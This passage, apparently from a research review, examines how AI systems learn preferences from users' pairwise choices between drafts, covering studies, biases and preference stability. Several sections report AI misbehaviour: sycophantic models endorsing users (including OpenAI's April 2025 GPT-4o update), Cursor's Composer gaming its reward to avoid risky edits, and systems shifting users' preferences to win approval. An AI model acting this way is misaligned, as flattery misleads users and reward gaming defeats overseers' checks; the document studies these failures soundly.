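The last step assumes that every pick reflects the user's true taste, as in the three-feature example. This speeds up learning, but one wrong click can rule out that taste. If each pick has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten picks are all correct is 60%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 3%. Pădurean and his co-authors argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task. If the picks contradict each other, the method uses the weights that fit them best.

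They first tested it on simulated users, played by GPT-4o-mini with a short written description. The score is how often the user preferred the final draft to the model's default answer:

| Method | Food suggestions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 98.7% after 19 questions | 94.7% after 49 |
| Same method, allowing for noise | 84.7% after 199 | 59.3% after 199 |
| Random pairs | 90.0% after 20 | 84.0% after 50 |

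The version that allows for noise ruled out possible tastes so slowly that it hit the limit of 199 questions. These simulated users suited UserAlign, because the researchers set GPT-4o-mini to answer with little random variation. But UserAlign also did well in a simpler test with users whose picks followed the noisy Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers then recruited 960 people. Half of the participants chose according to their own tastes and the rest played a character. Each person made 10 comparisons of food suggestions or 20 comparisons of images, for a single request. These are the results for people who used their own tastes:

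| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs | A random draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Most of the improvement came from asking people to make any comparisons at all. Five random comparisons raised the success rate for food from about 44% to 73%, and choosing the pairs carefully added another 6 points. For images, UserAlign's lead over random pairs was within the margin of error. Its advantage was clearer among people who played a character, perhaps because a written description gave them more definite preferences. With 10 food comparisons, its success rate for them was 89.2%, compared with 78.3% for random pairs.

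The session took about seven and a half minutes. That may be reasonable for an important picture, but the woman could write her own refusal in less time. UserAlign also starts from nothing with each new request, so the ten comparisons she made to choose a dinner would not help her choose tomorrow's.

### Learning from one user to the next

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a system that learns while people use it. Students arrive one at a time, and each asks a tutoring chatbot 24 questions. For every question, the system chooses two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the student picks one of the answers. The system starts with no data, and every answer it shows counts toward its regret.

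Their method, CODuel, learns how tastes vary among earlier students and uses this as the starting point for each new one. It scores each pair of styles roughly as follows and shows the pair with the lowest score:

score = regret now + (questions left) × (expected regret per question after this pick)

CODuel can therefore accept a worse pair now if the student's pick is likely to improve later answers. It also checks whether the pattern from earlier students helps predict picks. If it does not, CODuel learns about each student separately.

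Language models played all the students. The researchers ran three tests with 350 arrivals each, and measured how much of the avoidable regret from random pairs each method removed:

| Method | Eight types of student | 350 different students | 350 students with odd habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best existing method tested | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Learning each student separately | 30% | 27% | 28% |
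| Best possible weights for each student, chosen afterwards | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Borrowing from earlier students made the biggest difference; without it, CODuel's avoidable regret rose by about 30%. Looking ahead when choosing pairs hardly mattered. In a test on the development data, it reduced avoidable regret by 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that seemed best, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The top two styles often seem about equally good, so a student's pick between them may be informative anyway.

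These results are weak evidence of how quickly the system would learn real students' tastes, because no students took part. In a check of 204 comparisons, two of the researchers guessed which answer a described student would prefer. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulated student agreed with them slightly more often, 74% of the time with one and 73% with the other, so the simulation is a reasonable stand-in for the researchers' guesses about students.

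### Rating images for Midjourney

Midjourney's image generator is a widely used system of this kind. Users rank pairs of images, and the generator uses their choices to fill in whatever their prompts leave open. According to *Personalization (--p)*, the feature's 2024 announcement, a user needed roughly 200 rankings or likes before it worked. Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 in *Profiles and Moodboards*, which described profiles as fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improving at 2,000. The company did not explain how it measured this, and a stable profile can still misrepresent the user's taste.

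The pseudonymous writer gwern rated 5,445 pairs of images in a week. In an online discussion, gwern reported that personalisation clearly changed the images and helped to avoid the typical Midjourney look, but that ratings after the first 400 or so seemed to add very little. Many of the pairs had almost nothing in common, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. Someone choosing between those two could be responding to the subject, the medium, the colours or a flaw in one of the images.

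In that discussion, gwern recommended showing pairs that are as similar as possible except in aesthetics, and asking questions whose answers the system can't already predict. A user's prompt normally determines the subject of an image, so a pick based on subject is little use for learning which style the user wants. Using two images made from the same prompt would avoid most of that problem. The system also kept showing the swimsuit photographs after many rejections, when it should have been able to predict another rejection.

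Another user in the same discussion, flipvertical, had a different experience after ranking about 2,000 images, most of them poor and nothing like what they would want to make. The resulting profile still captured some of their main tastes, including a liking for narrative detail that they found hard to describe.

Random pairs can work this way if there are enough of them. Suppose two images differ in 101 equally important features. One noise-free pick raises the probability that the user likes any given feature of the chosen image from 50% to only 54%, but it does so for all 101 features at once. Thousands of these small changes could add up to a useful profile that covers even features nobody thought to ask about.

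These are two people's impressions, and neither ran a blind comparison of personalised and unpersonalised images. Nobody in the discussion tested gwern's guess that 50 well-chosen comparisons might do better than 1,500 of Midjourney's.

### Guessing the reason

A language model can suggest why somebody might have picked a draft. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues had models describe one person who would prefer the chosen draft and another who would prefer the rejected one. In one example, somebody asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake sale. The chosen answer is a simple yes, which suits a person who likes directness, while the rejected answer adds advice about packaging, which suits a more practical person.

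The best open model in their tests wrote descriptions that were 91% accurate, meaning that GPT-4o could usually tell which of the two answers a description was supposed to favour. A description can be accurate in this sense without giving the real reason for a person's pick. In the three-feature example, "she likes short emails" would fit the woman's choice even if she had chosen for the tone and the greeting.

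The descriptions are still useful for training a model to follow stated preferences. The researchers used DPO to train a small model on data to which they had added descriptions of people who would like the chosen answers. They compared it with an ordinary DPO model that saw the same descriptions only when answering. An AI judge found the new model's answers better suited to the described person in 43% of comparisons and worse suited in 29%. Ten students who wrote their own descriptions also found its answers more personal.

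The people whose picks this method uses don't have to do anything extra. But a model that follows any description of a user can also follow a harmful one. When Balepur and his co-authors described a user as a liar who wanted to mislead others, their model generated the claim that global warming was not increasing every year.

### Letting people correct the guess

Wojtowicz and his co-authors show people the system's guesses. A language model lists reasons people might choose each option in a set of examples, then condenses them into a few features, such as humour, suspense and emotional depth for films. The system learns a weight for each feature instead of thousands of weights that nobody can interpret.

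After each choice, the person sees what the system would infer from it. If the woman picked the short email, the system might show two inferences, that she likes brevity and that she likes informality. She could keep the first and remove the second, because the greeting had nothing to do with her choice. In another version, people can correct an inference by choosing one of five levels, from strong dislike to strong liking.

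The system combines these answers with the picks by minimising:

−sum of log σ(score of chosen option − score of rejected option) + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − w_stated|²

Here *w* is the list of weights, and w_stated is the list implied by the person's answers. The λ term is a ridge penalty. The μ term pulls *w* towards w_stated, and if μ is 0 the answers have no effect.

The researchers tested this with 450 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. In its data, even without corrections, the named features improved predictions of choices left out of training by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random features.

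The other two groups also reviewed three inferences after every choice. The table shows how much their answers improved predictions beyond what the named features had achieved with choices alone:

| Task | What people did | Gain with settings tuned afterwards | Gain with the settings used live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Kept or removed inferences | +4.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Dilemmas | Chose a level | +2.3 points | +1.1 points |
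| Films | Kept or removed inferences | −0.7 points | +0.1 points |
| Films | Chose a level | +2.6 points | +0.5 points |

Only the first of the live gains was statistically significant. The researchers tuned the later settings on one set of participants and tested them on others, so the larger gains are not just a result of testing on the tuning data. But a developer would need to run a pilot study for each new kind of choice to get those gains. The researchers also found features for chatbot answers, such as conciseness and formality, but did not test corrections to these features with people.

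People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the profile corrected with their answers, although it predicted their choices no better. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have counted the corrections as a success. People may also approve a plausible reason that did not affect their choice.

Reviewing three inferences after each of 20 choices adds 60 small decisions. The median session lasted about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 minutes for films, but these figures include people who only made choices, so they do not show how much time the reviews added. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and by the end of the session picks alone were nearly as informative as picks with corrections. A product could ask for corrections after each of the first few picks and then stop asking.

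## Why the chosen draft is not always the better one

Suppose the woman liked the short email when she clicked on it, found it curt when she reread it that evening, and noticed a month later that the host had stopped inviting her. A developer might take her pick as evidence of what pleased her at that moment, what she would endorse after thinking it over, or what served her later. Here it is evidence only that the email pleased her when she clicked.

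In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found similar experiences among real users. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then told it "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them went on believing the theories. Both outcomes were very rare. Asking users the next day would have revealed the regretted messages, but probably not the false beliefs.

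A developer who trains on picks to make drafts better for people relies on five premises:

1. She picked the draft for something in it, not for its place on the screen.
2. The qualities she saw in it were really there. If it seemed accurate, it was accurate.
3. She would still endorse the pick after thinking it over.
4. What she would endorse also serves her later.
5. All this stays true after a model has trained on such picks.

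Each premise is often true, but researchers have found cases where each one fails or may fail.

### Position on the screen

Someone who finds two drafts equally good may click on the nearer one, though this seems to matter little across large groups. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The model in the first position won 49.94% of the votes. This average could still hide individual habits, since people who favour the first position would cancel out people who favour the second. The data has no user identifiers, so nobody can check whether individuals have such habits.

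AI judges are much more sensitive to order than human annotators are. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in several languages, found that they kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time when the two answers swapped places. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examined language models choosing between texts, order decided the choice on a median of 40% of items. One model took the first text 92% of the time, and another only 11%. A developer who replaces human annotators with AI judges may therefore introduce a position effect that the human data did not have.

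### Length and formatting

A longer draft may contain a detail the reader needs, or it may only look more thorough. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models favour longer answers. In the newer *PRIMEAPE* data, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges chose it in 64.9%. When judging overall quality, people and AI judges chose the longer answer about equally often if the two answers were similar in length, but AI judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did if it was at least twice as long as the other.

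Long answers also tend to contain more headings and bold text. To separate these features, Zilinskas and colleagues added terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

Each γ estimates how a feature relates to votes after allowing for which models wrote the answers. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for each extra standard deviation of a feature:

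| Feature | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headings | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |

These effects are modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Length mattered far more among short answers, where an extra standard deviation went with 44.6% higher odds, compared with 6.3% among long ones. This suggests that people value sufficient detail more than length itself.

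The votes cannot show whether bold text sways people or whether better answers happen to use more of it. Telling these apart would take an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the words the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small check with human readers on 30 pairs in which one answer had headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the five AI judges favoured the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human readers did. The fifth judge was close to the human readers, so its preference may reflect a real gain in readability.

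### Confident wording

Suppose the woman decides to go to the dinner after all and asks a chatbot whether she can drink wine with her tablets. One draft says that it is perfectly safe, and the other says that it probably is but that she should ask a pharmacist. If the confident draft is wrong, she can't tell from what is on the screen.

Suppose also that confident wording adds 1 to a draft's utility and that an error takes away 3, but only if the reader notices it. If one reader in five notices, the confident, wrong draft wins 61% of the picks:

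0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−2) = 0.61

Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. If people pick a wrong answer because it sounds assertive, training on those picks would make such answers more common.

There is less recent evidence on confidence than on length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site's data, says that confident answers may win votes over equally informative cautious ones, but does not measure the effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied a related question using ratings in PRISM, the 2023 dataset behind PRISM-X. People saw longer answers as more factual, but how factual an answer seemed was almost unrelated to its density of numbers and names, a crude measure of information.

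In the same data, cautious phrases hardly affected ratings, while refusals and disclaimers lowered them. Raters therefore did not seem to mark down caveats in general. But counting cautious phrases does not separate necessary warnings from empty ones, so people could still be marking down the warnings they most need.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and others had earlier found that people prefer answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such answers affect people. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

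In one of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. These are the average differences on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Endorsing chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.04 |
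| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to reconcile. This is direct evidence that an answer can please people and still influence them in ways that may harm them later. But each person talked to only one chatbot, so nobody compared two drafts. The researchers also measured intentions, not what happened to the relationships, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval.

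In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship. So a developer who removed the compliments but kept the endorsement would probably not solve the problem.

### What people say they want and what they reward

People's general statements about what they want are a rough guide to what they would endorse after reflection. Before rating any answers, the PRISM participants used sliders to show how much they cared about attributes such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 of them. To allow for differences between people and requests, they looked at how each person rated different answers to the same message.

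They measured 12 features of each answer. Seven were meant to match attributes in the survey, and the other five, including length, were features the survey had not asked about. This is how some of them related to ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Feature | Rating points for each extra standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
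| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

The researchers then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more weight to the matching feature. On average, each standard deviation of priority raised that weight by 0.09 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The result depends on how the researchers measured the attributes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want. A count of cautious phrases, for example, is a poor measure of safety. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model, the average effect rose to 0.93 points. People who cared more about safety, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found safe. Matching each priority with the wrong attribute gave an effect of −0.06, so the 0.93-point effect wasn't just a general liking for good models.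 However, the opinions describe models rather than single answers, so they would not help much in choosing between two drafts from the same model.

Specific requests were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of such requests. At that rate, someone who asked for brevity one standard deviation more than average would still reward length by nearly 5 points. These preferences may be compatible, because half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and someone who wants brief answers can still find 40 words too few.

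Information about the individual improved predictions of which answers people preferred only slightly. A model of the whole group identified the preferred answer in 65.8% of pairs. Adding the most useful kinds of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11 points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company combines several rewards in training and had added one for this update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

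A new reward can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while the thumbs reward gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering answer 1.5. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.3. If the weights change to 40% and 60%, the candid answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

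A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so we can learn little from the case about training on comparisons. But comparisons may have influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model, although OpenAI does not give separate results for each measure.

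OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

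OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The case is therefore better evidence that user feedback can be favourable even when a model is sycophantic than that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy.

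### When the system changes what people pick

Drafts can also change a person's preferences, and researchers call such preferences influenceable. A system can then gain approval by getting the person to like what it already writes, instead of learning to write what they like.

Suppose a user approves of 60% of candid answers and 40% of flattering ones. Each flattering answer she reads makes her 5 percentage points more likely to approve of the next one, up to a maximum of 90%. Over 20 requests, candid answers would earn 12 approvals on average and flattering ones 15.25. A system that scores each answer separately would start with candid answers, but one that maximises total approvals would flatter her from the start. By the end her picks would favour flattery, so a log of her latest picks would make the system look well adapted to her.

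The reward models described earlier score one answer at a time, so they don't plan like this, but retraining can have a similar effect. Each new version is trained on picks by people who used the last one, and people who disliked it may have left. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to come back to a model that agreed with them. If the people who come back supply the next round of picks, more of those picks will favour agreeable answers.

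A model can exploit gaps in its reward, as Cursor's Composer did by asking questions to avoid risky edits. Training on people's choices also made the PRISM-X models more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations and flagged those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own or act against their own values. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

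Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users may simply have wanted to hand over a decision. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues followed the same people through several rounds of use and retraining. There is good evidence for parts of the feedback loop, but these studies do not show how strong the whole loop is.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to show the drafts in random order. Suppose the woman picks the short email 80% of the time when she reads both drafts, but one time in five she clicks the left one without reading either. If the short email is always on the left, she picks it 84% of the time, and if it is always on the right, 64%. Random order gives 74%, which doesn't depend on the layout but still makes her preference look weaker than it is. If she makes only a few picks, the short email may also be on the left most of the time by chance.

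For AI judges, a developer can show each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts. At the rate in *PRIMEAPE*, this would discard about a third of the comparisons.

Length-adjusted scores remove the estimated effect of length. Suppose a long email beats a short one 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and their difference in length accounts for an estimated 0.20 of that. The adjusted log-odds are 0.21, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, similar adjustments for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

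But a different ranking isn't necessarily better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Only 38 models appeared in both the rankings and the index, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could be due to chance.

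Correcting for length is even riskier when a system is learning one person's preferences. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how strongly each judge leans towards longer answers. The model can measure how much length affects the woman's picks, but not whether that effect is a bias or a real preference. If she really likes short emails, removing the effect of length would remove a preference the system is meant to learn.

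A developer could also ask her for a judgment later, after she has reread the email or heard from the host. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Delayed judgments can catch regret, but they miss harm that people never recognise, and a cold reply may have more to do with the host's mood than with the email. A system rewarded for satisfaction over many months also has more to gain from changing what people like.

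Separate accuracy checks would help with the question about wine and tablets, because a reviewer could look up the answer, but they would not help much in deciding whether an email is too cold. They also catch only the faults somebody has thought to test for. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

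A checklist can also be a worse guide to quality than people's picks. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge drafts for 30 legal tasks. One AI model had written the drafts, using different prompts meant to produce three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two drafts, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Scoring drafts against a detailed list of criteria put that one ahead only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. If the better drafts also tended to be longer, the lawyers may have picked some of them for their length.

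## Whether the same person would choose the same again

Picking the other draft a week later can reveal regret, but the woman may never have had much of a preference between her two emails. Before a system starts writing short emails for her, it needs an estimate of how often she would pick the short one again if shown the same two drafts. Researchers call this test–retest agreement.

Her preference can be stable in several ways. It is stable over time if she makes the same pick next week. It is stable across wordings if she makes the same pick when the chatbot phrases its question differently or when the drafts are slightly reworded. It is stable across tasks if she also favours the short email when she rates or edits the drafts instead of picking one.

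### Four explanations of a changed pick

Suppose the chatbot shows her the same two emails a week later and she picks the long one. There are four broad explanations:

| Explanation | What might have happened | What her picks would look like after many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Neither email mattered to her, so she clicked on one to get rid of the question | Close to an even split |
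| A preference formed on the spot | A friend had just complained about a curt message, so warmth was on her mind | Short or long, depending on what is on her mind |
| Measurement error | She misread a draft or clicked on the wrong one | Nearly always the same, with a few exceptions |
| A real change of mind | The host took offence at the short email | Short before the incident, long after it |

A single changed pick is consistent with all four kinds of response. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should identify which kinds they have collected before training on them, because the remedies differ. They would discard or give less weight to answers from people with no preference, and would fix a question or an interface that causes errors. They think a preference formed on the spot can still be useful if the developer treats it as weak evidence.

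### Answers without an opinion

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

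People's answers in the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second set of answers would have predicted the third better. On one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing, the answers closely matched a simple model in which some people never change their views and everyone else answers at random. Answers to other questions fitted this model less well.

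People have more concrete information when choosing between two emails than when answering an abstract question about policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers reflect stable preferences. But Converse's method works for drafts too, because comparing agreement over short and long intervals helps to separate random answers from real changes of mind.

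### Preferences formed while answering

People can also have an opinion that depends on how somebody asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff, such as:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

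The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who values one bet more should choose it and ask a higher price for it. Yet when students had chosen the safer bet, they asked a higher price for the riskier one 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they had chosen the safer bet.

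Students who had chosen the riskier bet asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time, so carelessness, which would have produced mistakes in both directions, does not explain the result. Indifference does not explain it either, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. A $16 prize would therefore affect the price more than the choice, which has no such starting point.

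In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and had two chances to reconsider each answer. They still reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes from such studies that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of revealing ones they already had. He asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. Someone who sees two email drafts side by side may notice that one is warmer, while someone who rates a single draft may only check that it serves its purpose. A profile learned from picks may therefore be a poor guide to the ratings the same person would give.

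Wording can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Some requests meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of these cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing. Some of the difference may come from a lack of knowledge, since both requests were technical and a reader who didn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily have missed the similarity.

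### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Among the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers sorted these into four categories:

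| Category | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement error | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 2% |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most people in PRISM had no opinion. The 25 non-attitudes make up only 3.7% of the 683 similar pairs. The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They classed inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the researchers classed this as a preference formed on the spot because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive. Both explanations are reasonable, but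 the ratings alone do not show what either person was thinking.

Also, these are ratings, not picks. PRISM participants rated up to four answers on the same screen, so the same greeting might score 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to three equally good ones. A person whose ratings vary this much might still pick the same greeting every time.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces. They secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs, then asked people to explain their choices. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

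Wu tested whether people object when an AI answer they rejected is presented as the one they chose. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

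People may have noticed some of the 91% of swaps that nobody objected to. Some people's justifications described the answer they had really picked, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Anyone who noticed may not have wanted to complain, or may have blamed the website. The answers also came from strangers' conversations, so people had little reason to remember them.

Wu argues that these results cast doubt on the labels used in RLHF, but the 91% is not an error rate for picks, because an ordinary labelling site records the click and does not swap it afterwards. The experiment also did not measure test–retest agreement, since nobody compared the same pair twice.

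The experiment gives a more direct reason to worry about products that ask people to confirm or explain their picks. The woman might agree that she chose an email for its warmth when she had chosen the other one. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping the face people had chosen for another influenced their later choices. A system that wrongly told her she liked long emails could therefore nudge her towards liking them.

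### The same menu days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct but very small retest of choices between AI answers. The researchers took questions from participants' own ChatGPT histories and generated two answers to each, one of them using stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten people compared 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier picks hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

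People picked the same answer again more often when they had first called it "much better" (34 of 46, or 73.9%) than "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%). Choice models predict this, because a small utility gap leads to more reversals, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

The overall figure is also uncertain. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 77%, but they came from only ten people, so the interval should be wider. The scale also included "about the same", and choosing that the second time counted as a disagreement, so random answers would have matched less than half the time.

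Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger retest, though not with AI drafts. In each of several sessions over up to two weeks, people decided 60 times which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave something other than their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were more evenly balanced. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed too few sessions to be included. If those who stayed were more careful than those who left, people in general change their answers more often than this.

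Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often, which suggests that some of the variation was not random. Many people relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that came from reflection, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why people changed.

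Unstable choices also limited how well personal models worked. When the researchers trained a model on most of a person's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### What 68% agreement implies

Suppose the woman leans towards the short email, and each pick follows that leaning with probability *q*. Two picks agree if both follow the leaning or both go against it:

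agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If a person's two picks agree 68% of the time, the chance *q* that a single pick matches her leaning is 0.8, since both picks match it with probability 0.64 and both go against it with probability 0.04. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39. A majority of three picks matches her leaning 90% of the time (0.512 for all three plus 0.384 for exactly two), and a majority of five does so 94% of the time.

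Even on its own terms, this is a rough estimate. The interval from 57% to 77% agreement gives values of *q* from 0.69 to 0.87. The calculation also makes four assumptions:

- The leaning is fixed. If some people changed their minds during the three days, *q* on any one day was higher than 0.8.
- The picks are independent. If people remembered and repeated their earlier picks for a fifth of the pairs, agreement on the rest was only 60%, and *q* for those was 0.72.
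- There are only two possible answers, whereas the retest also allowed ties.
- Every person and every pair has the same *q*.

The assumption that *q* is the same for every pair matters most. Agreement would also be 68% if people had firm preferences in 36% of the pairs and chose at random in the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. This is Converse's model applied to drafts. Taking a majority of several picks would then be useless, because the first pick would already match any firm preference, and people would have no preference in the other pairs.

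A third pick would not show which account is right, because both predict that all three picks will match 52% of the time. A fourth pick would help:

| Result of four picks | Every pick follows a leaning 80% of the time | 36% firm preferences, 64% random |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three and one | 44% | 32% |
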